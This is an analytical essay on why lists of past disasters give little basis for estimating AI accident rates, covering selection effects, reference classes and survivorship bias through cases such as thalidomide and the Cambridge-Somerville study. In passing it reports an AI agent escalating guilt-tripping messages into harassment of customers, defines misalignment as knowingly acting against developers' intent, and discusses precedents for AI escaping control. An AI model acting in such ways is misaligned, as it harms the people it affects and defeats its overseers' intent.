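# Selection effects and reference class choice in estimating AI accident risk from past harms

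## How past harms are used to argue about AI accidents

An AI accident occurs when an AI system causes harm that neither its makers nor its users intended. AI systems are new and change quickly, so there is only a short record from which to estimate how much accidental harm to expect. Many writers therefore turn to older things that people introduced to do good, such as drugs, social programs, chemicals, and aircraft. All of these, including AI systems, are commonly called interventions.

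The usual argument is that well-meant interventions have often caused unexpected harm, AI is a well-meant intervention, and so AI will cause unexpected harm. Two cases that support the first premise are thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and the Cambridge-Somerville study, an American program against delinquency whose participants turned out worse than the boys it had left alone. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) offers thalidomide as a lesson for AI regulation.

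*The Nemesis Effect* applies the pattern to hospitals. Its examples of medicine backfiring include drug-resistant microbes, a European limit on working hours, and new technologies that led surgeons and anaesthetists to lose skills. It then discusses what AI might do to clinical practice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the spacecraft Mariner 1 crashed because of a missing hyphen, and warns that one misplaced character could cause an accident in AI.

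Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on the Challenger explosion, Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but they dispute part of the first premise. In their view, people inside the organizations usually knew about the hazards beforehand, and the organizations did not act. Before the Challenger explosion, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. If Kroll and colleagues are right, many of the famous precedents followed ignored warnings and were not surprises. They were still accidents, because nobody wanted the harm.

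### Merton's five causes

A standard source for the first premise is "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", a 1936 paper in which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons why deliberate action has results that the actor did not foresee. People may not know enough, or may have no time to find out. They may be mistaken, often because they assume that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they ignore other effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their basic values may require the action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction may change the behavior it concerns. For example, Marx forecast growing misery for workers, and the forecast helped to spur the labor organizing that slowed the process.

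Merton's five causes explain why actions have unforeseen consequences, but they do not imply any particular rate of unforeseen harm. Merton also warned against treating "unforeseen" as if it meant "undesirable". An irrigation scheme can spread waterborne disease, and another scheme can bring a benefit that nobody planned, but a list of unforeseen harms would include only the first.

### What counts as an accident

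Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that AI risks were usually divided into accidents and misuse. A self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something has had an accident, while a person who makes a fake video to disrupt an election is misusing AI. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) has a less obvious example. A company tells an AI agent to keep customers from cancelling. The agent finds that guilt-tripping messages work, sends more of them, and ends up harassing people. The harassment is an accident because the company didn't want it, but it would be misuse if the company had ordered it.

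*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes mistakes from misalignment. Mistakes are harms that the AI system did not know it would cause, such as burning out a power line that needed maintenance, while misalignment covers cases where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Both are accidents in the sense above, because that definition depends on what the makers and users intended.

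Harm caused by negligence is hard to classify as accident or misuse. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a person. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. In a discussion on LessWrong, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents even though they blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage is more practical for counting accidents, because it is usually easier to establish that nobody intended a death than to agree on who was at fault.

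Harm can also occur when every system works as its owners wish. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such risks structural. As a comparison, they cite the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking schedules may have pushed governments to mobilize quickly and all at once. Such harms often involve no single event to count, so accident rates mostly exclude them.

Published tallies of AI "incidents" include more than accidents. The OECD's 2024 definition, as quoted by the website beSpacific, covers any event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to certain harms, including through misuse. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, separates harm caused by errors, bias or design in ordinary use from harm caused by misuse, which it defines as use outside the system's purpose. Under that rule, if someone causes harm by using a chatbot for something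 its provider never had in mind, the harm counts as misuse even if nobody intended it.

Iatrogenic harm is a medical term for the damage that well-meant treatment does to a patient, and writers later extended it to social programs. In the essay *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, de Kok calls such harm preventable. A commenter objected that a bruise from a blood test is also iatrogenic, even though nobody did anything wrong, and de Kok accepted the point.

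The essay's main case is both an iatrogenic harm and an AI accident. An algorithm from the company Optum chose patients for extra care based on past spending and overlooked more than half of the Black patients with complex conditions. According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers had worried about bias but did not see that the spending figures would introduce it.

### Why ten disasters give no rate

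Estimating risk from past cases requires three more terms. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as the number of patients who took a drug. A base rate is the frequency of an outcome within a set of past cases. If 4 of 100 new drugs injured patients, the base rate of injury is 4%. The reference class is that set of cases, and someone has to choose it. For a medical chatbot, it might be new drugs, medical devices or consumer software.

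Suppose a writer accurately lists ten school programs that left pupils worse off, and each story is appalling. We still can't estimate how dangerous a new school program is without knowing how many programs were tried in total.

| Programs in the class | Harmful programs on the list | Base rate, if the list is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

The same ten stories are consistent with every row of the table. If the writer missed some harmful programs, the base rate is higher than the table gives, so we can conclude only that the rate is at least 10/N, where N is the number of programs in the class. If N is unknown, this lower limit can be almost anything. A longer list does not solve the problem, because its length depends partly on how long the writer kept looking. A writer who looks for ten failures and then stops will find ten in any class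 that contains at least ten.

The rate of harm also depends on whether we count programs or the pupils exposed to them. Suppose the reference class has 200 programs with 500 pupils each, and 25 pupils were harmed in each of the ten harmful programs. Then 5% of the programs did harm, but only 250 of 100,000 pupils, or 0.25%, were harmed. A ministry deciding whether to launch a program needs the rate for programs, while a parent wants to know the rate for pupils.

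Kroll and colleagues trace disasters to conditions such as permanent rush, hidden bad news and misplaced incentives, and they write that these preconditions "exist widely within the information technology sector". Their prevalence is a reason for worry, but it also makes them weaker predictors. If nearly every technology company rushes and few end in catastrophe, rushing alone does little to predict which ones will. The paper comes closer to giving an accident rate in its account of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's program for assuring the quality of hull work, because it considers the submarines that were not lost as well as the one that was. Since the program began, the Navy has lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine. The one submarine it has lost at sea in that time, the USS Scorpion, was not certified because it had returned to service after a shortened overhaul that left out safety-critical work.

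Shah and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the human record. They argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and that it should work about as well on the mistakes of AI systems. They give no figure either. They concede that their conclusion depends partly on a high threshold for severe harm, which includes only harm that significantly hurts humanity and so excludes a self-driving car crash. Their conclusion also doesn't cover misalignment, which they consider a much more likely source of severe harm. A list of harmful drugs and their conclusion can therefore both be accurate, because they concern different outcomes.

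The premise that well-meant interventions often end badly also applies to attempts to make AI safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, warns that policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", though waiting for conclusive evidence is also dangerous. Shah and colleagues make a similar point with airline deregulation in the United States, which they say brought economic gains with no loss of safety. If this premise holds, it counts against both a new AI system and a new rule that restrains it. Choosing between them requires some idea of how often each kind of intervention ends badly.

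### Possible and likely

A single case is still enough to refute the claim that something cannot happen. Kroll and colleagues describe how, on Space Shuttle mission STS-124, a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control modules began to read the same sensors differently. This would surprise many engineers, who would assume that a broken part simply stops working. The case shows that such a failure is possible, however many missions flew without one.

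Showing that a failure is likely requires a failure rate. The loss of Mariner 1 shows that one missing character can destroy a spacecraft, but estimating the risk from the next one would require knowing how many other missing characters went into flight software and caused no harm.

"AI will cause harm that nobody expects" can mean two things, and arguments about AI often shift from the weaker claim to the stronger one. The weaker claim is that some AI system will eventually hurt somebody. This is already established without evidence from the history of drugs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses among the documented results of AI failures. The stronger claim is that a typical AI system will probably do serious damage. Precedents from outside AI matter mainly for this claim, but a list of past harms gives it very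 little support without a count of all the cases, harmful or not, from which the list was drawn.

The possibility of an accident can be reason enough to act if even one would be unacceptable. Shah and colleagues recall that Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists had no precedents to count, and they ruled out the danger through theoretical analysis.

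Other arguments from past disasters do not depend on a harm rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 to illustrate that strict oversight has often come only after a catastrophe. A medicine killed over 100 people, which led the United States to require approval before a drug goes on sale. This claim about how laws come about can be correct whether dangerous drugs are common or rare.

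### Four places where the estimate can fail

Getting from a list of disasters to a rate for AI involves recording, interpretation, the choice of a class, and transfer.

To estimate risk from past harms, people first have to notice a harm, connect it with the intervention and write it down. They also have to keep track of the interventions that did no harm, because calculating a rate of harm requires the total number of interventions.

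Careful people interpret the same recorded case differently. Kroll and colleagues describe the Uber crash as a failure to recognize a bicyclist, with a safety driver who was in no position to intervene. Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress that the car detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to have prevented the crash if the engineers had left it on. Under the first interpretation, the crash adds to the rate of machine perception failures, while under the second it adds to the rate of failures caused by managers and engineers who trade safety for appearances.

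The choice of reference class also affects the estimate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that researchers on domestic AI safety rules draw lessons from nuclear power and other high-risk sectors such as civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. The list includes no everyday technologies such as word processors or bicycles. This is sensible for designing a safety regime, since the listed sectors already have one. But anyone who uses these sectors to estimate how often new technologies do harm is starting from a group that other people picked for its dangers and that regulators have since worked hard to make safer.

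The last step is to apply the past record to AI, and Boeing's dealings with its regulators show how this kind of transfer can go wrong. By Kroll and colleagues' account, Boeing argued that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well on a military tanker, the KC-46. The subsystem differed in important ways on the MAX, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed. The case closely matches Merton's second cause. Boeing relied on a past success, but a past failure needs the same check, which is whether the new case resembles the old one in whatever caused the outcome. Kroll and colleagues believe that AI meets this condition, because organizations, incentives and procedures, which fail in familiar ways, are as much a part of an AI system in use as its models are. A reader who thinks the model itself is the new and dangerous part will trust the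 old rates less, and history alone will not show whether they are too high or too low.

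## Why disasters are recorded and quiet successes are not

Anyone who estimates harm from history has to start with the cases recorded in newspapers, court files or textbooks. Harmful interventions tend to leave more records than harmless ones, so the recorded cases look worse than interventions in general. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the available cases don't represent all cases. Its size depends on three numbers.

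### The recorded share

The true harm rate, h, is the share of all interventions in a class that caused harm, whether or not anyone noticed. The recording probability is the chance that a case enters the record. Call it p for harmful cases and q for harmless ones. Out of N interventions, hN do harm, and on average hpN of those reach the record, along with (1 − h)qN of the harmless ones. The recorded share, meaning the proportion of harmful cases among all the cases on record, is therefore

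hp / (hp + (1 − h)q).

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 interventions do harm, and that half of the harmful cases are recorded, but only 1% of the harmless ones are. The record then holds 25 of the 50 harmful cases and, on average, 9.5 of the 950 harmless ones. A reader who took this record at face value would think that about 72% of interventions do harm (25 out of 34.5), when the true figure is 5%.

The formula is simpler in odds, the ratio of harmful cases to harmless ones:

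recorded odds = true odds × p/q.

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 19 and p/q is 50, so the recorded odds are 50 to 19, or 72% again. This figure depends only on the ratio of p to q. If archivists doubled both, the record would be twice as long, but the misleading 72% would not change.

| True harm rate | Recorded share if p/q = 1 | Recorded share if p/q = 10 | Recorded share if p/q = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
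| 1% | 1% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 72% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% | 93% |

A recorded share of 34% appears twice in the table, once for a true harm rate of 5% and once for a rate of 1%. We can't tell from the record alone which rate is right. If we knew p/q, we could divide the recorded odds by it to recover the true rate, but estimating q requires counting the harmless cases that nobody wrote about.

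The value of p also varies among harmful cases. A drug that kills thousands of people will almost certainly be recorded, while one that gives some patients a rash may not be. The formula still works if p is the average, but the recorded harms will be more severe than the typical harm. A list of famous disasters therefore tends to overstate how bad harms are as well as how common they are. Under-reporting has the opposite effect because it lowers p.

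### Thalidomide and iodized salt

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a safe sedative, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, reports that it reached 46 countries and caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, independently identified the cause in 1961. By 1962 the drug was off the market in most of the world.

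The thalidomide case had almost everything that can raise p. The injuries were shocking and visible and had a single, named cause, which made them news. Survivors sued distributors such as Distillers, which sold the drug in Britain and Australia, and the lawsuits created records. A report sponsored by the British government followed in 1964. Thalidomide also became a teaching case, because it changed how companies test drugs. Mice, the usual test animals, turned out to be less sensitive to it than rabbits or primates, and regulators came to expect tests in several species.

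Later writers who look for harm find thalidomide first. It "structured all subsequent debates over iatrogenic birth defects", according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, a history of the dispute over a hormonal pregnancy test. Searching for harm can raise p in less famous cases too. For example, scientists testing whether chemicals cause cancer in rodents have often started with the ones they already suspected.

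Thalidomide is one of the best-documented disasters in medicine, but Vargesson writes that nobody will ever know precisely how many women took the drug. Without an exact figure, we can't calculate the risk to each woman who took it.

The United States escaped most of the damage from thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a physician at the Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval. President Kennedy gave her an award for it. People remember her decision because the drug did so much damage elsewhere. If every country had refused thalidomide, her decision would probably have left little record beyond a rejected application.

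Salt iodization is a success on at least the same scale, but the public remembers it far less. Iodine deficiency causes goiter, a swelling of the thyroid gland, and harms brain development before birth. *Eliminating Iodine Deficiency in China* reports that Chinese researchers found children in iodine-deficient areas without supplements scored on average 12.45 IQ points lower than children who had enough iodine. *Household Coverage with Adequately Iodized Salt Varies Greatly between Countries* reports that the share of the world's population using adequately iodized salt rose from under 20% in 1990 to 75% in 2014.

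In *Estimating the Health and Economic Benefits of Universal Salt Iodization Programs*, Gorstein, Bagriansky and colleagues (2020) count 113 iodine-deficient countries in 1993 and 19 in 2019. They caution that the comparison is rough, because the earlier count relied on goiter and the later one on iodine in urine. *Salt Reduction and Iodine Fortification Policies Are Compatible* estimates that salt iodization has prevented 720 million clinical cases so far and prevents 20.5 million cases in newborns every year, at a cost of at most six US cents per person per year.

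Most of those newborns would presumably have had milder injuries than the thalidomide children. But if only one in a thousand of the prevented cases would have been as severe, iodized salt would spare about 20,500 children a year from injuries that severe, roughly twice the total number that thalidomide is known to have injured.

These successes leave few records because their benefit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Researchers get the 720 million figure by comparing actual cases with predicted ones, and nobody can identify a particular child whom the salt protected. As a result, there are no lawsuits, anniversaries or news photographs.

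Iodization can also do some harm. *Iodine in Health and Disease* points out that too much iodine can cause an overactive thyroid. If the outcome definition counts any injury, iodized salt belongs with thalidomide among the harmful interventions. Counting them alike would be consistent with that definition but useless for most decisions.

### How uneven the coverage is

It is hard to measure p/q for interventions, but researchers have measured how unevenly newspapers cover deaths. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) counted the deaths from 41 causes reported in 184 days of a local Oregon newspaper. The newspaper reported no deaths from 19 of the causes, including diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis. Homicide killed 23% fewer Americans than suicide, yet the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides. A homicide was therefore about 12.5 times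 as likely as a suicide to appear in the paper. If p/q were that high for interventions, a true harm rate of 5% would produce a recorded share of about 40%.

Recent figures are more lopsided. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Among the 15 causes it includes, heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of deaths and 7% of coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, while heart disease's share of coverage was about a tenth of its share of deaths, so homicide got more than 400 times as much coverage per death as heart disease.

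Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year, and its share of news coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths. That figure is probably too high because the count includes articles about terrorism in conflicts, as Acisu (2025) explains in the notes on method. The general pattern is more secure, since Acisu's team found similar results when they repeated the analysis with more than 200 American news sources.

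Common events get little news coverage partly because they are not new. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. A drug that works as expected is just as repetitive, and there is no death to report. The studies compare coverage of different causes of death, so they do not measure the gap in coverage between harmful and harmless interventions, which could well be wider.

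It is less clear whether uneven coverage also distorts what people believe. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought so. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students they surveyed knew that strokes were the more common cause of death. Warning people about the bias and asking them to avoid it made no difference. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalyzed these data together with a German and a Swiss replication. In all three datasets, the media gave dramatic causes of death too much attention, but people overestimated those causes only in the original American data. Across the datasets, people's estimates followed the deaths they knew of in their own social circles rather than media coverage.

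Pachur's result is reassuring for everyday risks, where people can check newspaper reports against their own experience, but probably less so for drug disasters or AI accidents. Few readers know enough drug developers or AI engineers to have heard about the products that caused no trouble, so they have little to compare with the published cases.

### A catalog of precedents

A writer who collects only harmful cases sets q to zero. The economist James Miller did this openly in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), which describes thirteen ways that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could go wrong and pairs each with "concrete precedents where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm". The precedents include Cortés's defeat of the Aztecs, Soviet factories that met tonnage quotas by making a few huge, useless nails, and Chinese suppliers who put melamine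 in milk because buyers tested for nitrogen as a stand-in for protein.

Miller wants to show people who dismiss worries about superintelligence as fearmongering that the worries "track recurring failure modes in our world". Choosing harmful cases is a reasonable way to do that. One nail factory is enough to show that people can meet a target while defeating its purpose. Similar behavior by milk suppliers, credit rating agencies and schools suggests that the problem was not unique to Soviet planning. The catalog also gives safety researchers specific mechanisms to look for.

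Miller's collection of cases can't show how often such harms happen. Ten of the cases concern hired forces that turned on their employers or escaped their control, including the Praetorian Guard, which once auctioned off the Roman throne, and the Wagner Group, which sent armored convoys toward Moscow in 2023. To learn how dangerous it is to hire such forces, we would also need the cases in which they did their job and left peacefully. If no successes are recorded (q = 0), harms make up 100% of the recorded cases for any true harm rate above zero. Miller could therefore have found the same ten cases whether one in two hired forces rebelled or one in five hundred. Databases of AI incidents have the same limitation, because they include a case only when something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong.

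Even the chosen cases include some quiet success. The Janissaries, an Ottoman corps of slave soldiers, killed one reforming sultan and blocked the reforms of another. By Miller's own account, they had earlier served the court for generations as disciplined infantry. The Janissaries are one harmful case out of one if we count corps, but their harm rate is much lower if we count years of service.

Miller does sometimes make claims about frequency, such as that revolutionary movements "almost always" find that their most urgent task is to seize as much power as possible. The examples are the Bolsheviks, the Jacobins, and the Cuban, Iranian and Chinese revolutionaries, all of whom took power. Miller leaves out movements that shared power, gave it up or never came close to it, and whether "almost always" is true depends on those movements too.

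Many of the precedents also differ from an AI accident because they were not interventions that went wrong. The Aztecs, for example, did not build or hire Cortés. The mercenaries are a closer match, since their employers brought them in to help.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller agreed that the paper "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses". Such cases would help explain why some rulers kept control of their guards and others lost it. But they would not establish how often defenses fail, because the author would decide how many to include. If the paper listed ten failures, adding ten successful defenses would suggest a failure rate of 50%, and adding forty would suggest 20%.

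### The hiding hand

Picking cases by their outcome can also make the world look better than it is. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman described 11 projects financed by the World Bank. One was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, 85% of the bamboo that supplied it flowered and died. The managers found other sources of pulp, and the mill survived. Hirschman concluded that planners typically underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. He thought this ignorance was useful because it gets people to start projects they would otherwise be afraid to try, and he called this the Hiding Hand. If he was right, unforeseen trouble usually ends well, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson people draw from thalidomide.

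Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, objects that Hirschman privately admitted wanting "to emphasize unexpected successes" but did not tell his readers. Statisticians call this sampling on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the outcome the study is supposed to explain. In the terms used above, Hirschman pushed p toward zero, and Miller did the same to q.

Flyvbjerg tested the Hiding Hand on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. If it were typical, projects that cost more than planned would usually make up for it with even larger unexpected benefits. Instead, the average project cost more than planned and delivered smaller benefits. Rail projects, for example, cost 40% more than estimated and attracted 34% fewer passengers. The Hiding Hand failed in about 80% of projects.

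Cases that fit Hirschman's theory were still easy to find in the same data. The Great Belt toll bridge in Denmark cost 45% more than planned but was used 90% more than forecast. Only 327 of the projects had figures for both costs and benefits. If a fifth of those fit the theory, Flyvbjerg could have cited about 65 true success stories, six times as many as Hirschman had, even though the theory failed for the other four fifths.

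*Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (Ika, 2018) argues that Flyvbjerg tested a straw man, and finds that the Hiding Hand prevailed in a sample of 161 World Bank projects. *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) reports that 75% of the dams studied did better than anticipated and 25% failed.

Flyvbjerg's measure may account for some of the difference. He followed convention in counting only construction costs and first-year benefits, which misses any benefit that grows later. His sample is also not random. He included projects for which he could get data, and he rejected about half of the benefit data as too poor. The 80% is therefore not a settled figure for large projects in general. But these critics answered him with their own samples, which other people can check and extend, and that does more to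 settle the question than adding another story to Hirschman's eleven would have.

### Listing the interventions first

Researchers can avoid this bias by listing the interventions first and looking up their outcomes afterwards. They choose a class and a period, then find a list made before the results were known, such as a register of newly approved drugs or a bank's record of loans. They take every entry, or a random sample, and define the outcome before looking anything up. Harmful and harmless cases then have the same chance of entering the sample, so p/q is 1 and the recorded share matches the true harm rate, apart from chance.

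The sample does not need to be large. If 10 out of 200 randomly chosen interventions did harm, the estimated rate is 5%, with a margin of error from roughly 3% to 9%. That is a better guide to frequency than a thousand disasters collected from newspapers. The method would also work for Miller's mercenaries: a historian could take every contract that an Italian city signed with a mercenary captain in a given century and count how many captains turned against the city.

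Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. Suppose that 10 of the 200 interventions did harm, 150 did not, and the outcomes of the other 40 are unknown. The harm rate in the sample is then anywhere from 5%, if all 40 were harmless, to 25%, if all 40 did harm. Dropping the 40 would give 6.25%, but this assumes that the missing cases are like the rest. They may not be, since people who run a failing program have less reason to publish its results.

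The list itself can also leave things out. A register of drugs approved in the United States around 1960 would not contain thalidomide, because Kelsey withheld approval, while a list of drugs on sale in West Germany would. Anyone who uses either list to estimate the risk from a new AI system first has to decide whether that system must get past a strict regulator. If it must, the American list is the better guide, and otherwise the German one is.

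## Harms that never enter the record

Listing the interventions first helps little if nobody recorded the harm they did. These missing cases cause survivorship bias, a selection effect in which only cases that passed some filter remain visible. The standard example is the statistician Abraham Wald's study of damage to American aircraft, which he did for a research group at Columbia University during the Second World War.

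In the popular version of the story, Wald tells officers to armor the places where returning planes have the fewest bullet holes, because planes hit there did not return. The officers had wanted to armor the places with the most. Wald's 1943 memoranda are more mathematical. In one worked example, 400 aircraft fly out and 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The returning planes took 102 hits, none of them fatal, so an analyst who looked only at these planes might conclude that hits are harmless.

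Wald assumed that hits had brought down all 20 missing planes and that every hit was equally dangerous. Let s be the chance of surviving one hit. If 32 planes came back with one hit, then about 32/s must have been in line for one, and similarly 20/s² for two. Since 320 of the 400 planes came back untouched, the other 80 were hit, so

32/s + 20/s² + 4/s³ + 2/s⁴ + 2/s⁵ = 80.

The solution is s ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. Wald could work this out because he knew how many planes had taken off.

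Survivorship bias can make interventions look either safer or more dangerous than they are. In Abraham Wald's study of bombers that returned from combat, hits looked too safe because the planes with fatal hits were missing from the sample. A list of famous disasters makes interventions look too dangerous because it leaves out the harmless ones, as a survey of only the wrecked planes would. The filters below all remove harmful cases, so they make interventions look too safe.

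### Harm that is hard to notice

Thalidomide caused injuries that were otherwise very rare, so doctors had reason to look for a cause. Harm is much harder to notice when an intervention makes a common problem slightly more common. Suppose a drug raises the share of elderly patients who have a heart attack within ten years from 10% to 12%. Among 10,000 patients, the drug would cause 200 heart attacks on top of the 1,000 that would have happened anyway, and doctors couldn't tell which were which. A ten-year trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

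### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The best-known example of harm that was hard to notice is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study. Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, founded it in 1935 because he was appalled by how badly reformatories worked. Research on a Massachusetts reformatory had found that 80% of its former inmates reoffended. Cabot wanted to test his belief that a steady friendship with an adult could keep boys out of trouble in the first place.

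*Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes the study's design. Cabot's staff recruited 650 boys from working-class areas of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, including similar numbers whom teachers rated "average" and "difficult". Psychologists matched them into 325 pairs on 142 variables, such as health, aggressiveness and home life. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help, with a few exceptions, mainly to keep brothers in the same group. In 1942, wartime shortages led the staff to drop 72 pairs, which left 506 boys.

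Case workers visited the treated boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reports that more than half of these boys received tutoring, over 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and almost half went to summer camp. The boys in the control group got no special services.

The first two follow-ups found no clear effect. By 1948, 96 treated boys and 92 controls from the original 325 pairs had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 treated men and 95 controls from the remaining 253 pairs had been convicted of a serious crime, although the treated men had fewer convictions in total (315 against 344). An evaluator with only these results would have concluded that the program was ineffective but harmless.

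Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, began looking for the men again in 1975, thirty years after the program ended. She and her assistants found records for 494 of the 506. Compared with the controls, the treated men were more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have a stress-related disorder such as high blood pressure, and to have died before the age of 35. They had less prestigious jobs and more often found their work unsatisfying. Among the men who had committed a crime, the treated men were more likely to have committed more than one.

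McCord also combined the most serious results into one measure: conviction for a serious crime, death before 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. At least one of these applied to 42% of the treated men and 32% of the controls, a difference of about 25 men out of 253. If we treat the two groups as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 2 to 18 percentage points, so the harm could have been small or large.

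NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995) reports that about two thirds of the treated men felt the program had helped them. In Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, one of McCord's assistants recalls men saying that they would have gone to prison without their counselors. McCord had expected benefits too, and was so surprised that she redid the analysis from scratch. Her son, who had helped track down the men, was mentoring a boy at the time and stopped when she told him the results.

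Each man knew how his own life had gone, but not how it would have gone without the counselor. The control group supplied that comparison only for the treated men as a whole, so nobody can say which 25 of them the program harmed. Without the controls, researchers would have seen that 42% of a group of boys from poor neighborhoods had turned out badly, and they would probably have blamed the neighborhoods. Even with controls, they would have had no clear difference to report if they had not followed the men for so long.

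It is still unclear why the program did harm. McCord first suggested that it disillusioned the boys by raising their expectations without giving them the means to meet them. Another theory is that the boys came to depend on their counselors and suffered when the program ended. McCord later favored "deviancy training", in which boys encourage each other's bad behavior, for example by laughing at stories about break-ins. Gottfredson (2010) also found deviancy training in an after-school program. McCord found much of the harm among boys who had gone to the summer camps, especially those who went more than once. But counselors chose which boys went to camp rather than assigning them at random, and they may have picked boys who were already heading for trouble. The camp result is therefore much weaker evidence than the comparison between the two full groups.

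Later researchers have questioned whether the treatment did harm. Gottfredson pointed out that the control boys had a slightly better start on 19 of 20 background variables. Such variables tend to be correlated and the differences were mostly small, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. But some differences were not trivial. For example, the father was absent from the homes of 31% of the treated boys and 23% of the controls, a gap almost as large as the one in McCord's combined measure. Chance differences between the groups after the coin toss could explain part of what McCord found.

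The most recent follow-up, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019), looked only at deaths. It traced the men until 2017, when the survivors were about 83 to 91. In the 235 pairs with complete data, 220 treated men and 210 controls had died. The relative risk was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11), so the difference was not statistically significant. Welsh and colleagues concluded that the earlier effect on mortality had not persisted.

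But total deaths are a poor test of this, because nearly everyone has died by 90, regardless of what happened to them at ten. Early deaths are more informative, but there were few of them. The relative risk of death before 40 was 1.15, with an interval from 0.55 to 2.43, which is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a doubling of the risk. The new data therefore weaken the claim that the program killed people early, but don't refute it. They also don't address crime, drinking or mental illness. The program probably did some harm, but its size is very uncertain.

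This is one of the most closely studied social programs in history, with random assignment, detailed records and more than seventy years of follow-up, yet whether it did harm is still disputed. Similar harm from an ordinary program, with no control group and a satisfaction survey at the end, would therefore almost certainly go unnoticed.

### Unreported drug reactions

People sometimes notice a harm and don't report it. Health authorities rely heavily on doctors and other professionals to report harmful reactions to medicines. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for such reactions, and checked what share of them had reached the official reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

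In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all adverse drug reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions.

If 94% of reactions go unreported, the true number is about 17 times the number reported. At 82% it is under 6 times, and at 98% it is 50 times. An estimate that corrects for underreporting with the 94% figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

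Reporting rates also vary widely by place and type of reaction. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Only 4% had reached the national monitoring program. At one Australian center, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* suggests that harms go unrecorded both because people fail to notice them and because they fail to report them. Of 55 surveyed health professionals who had never reported a reaction, 43 said they had never come across a suspected one. Among the 77 who had reported at least once, only about half said they always reported the reactions they suspected.

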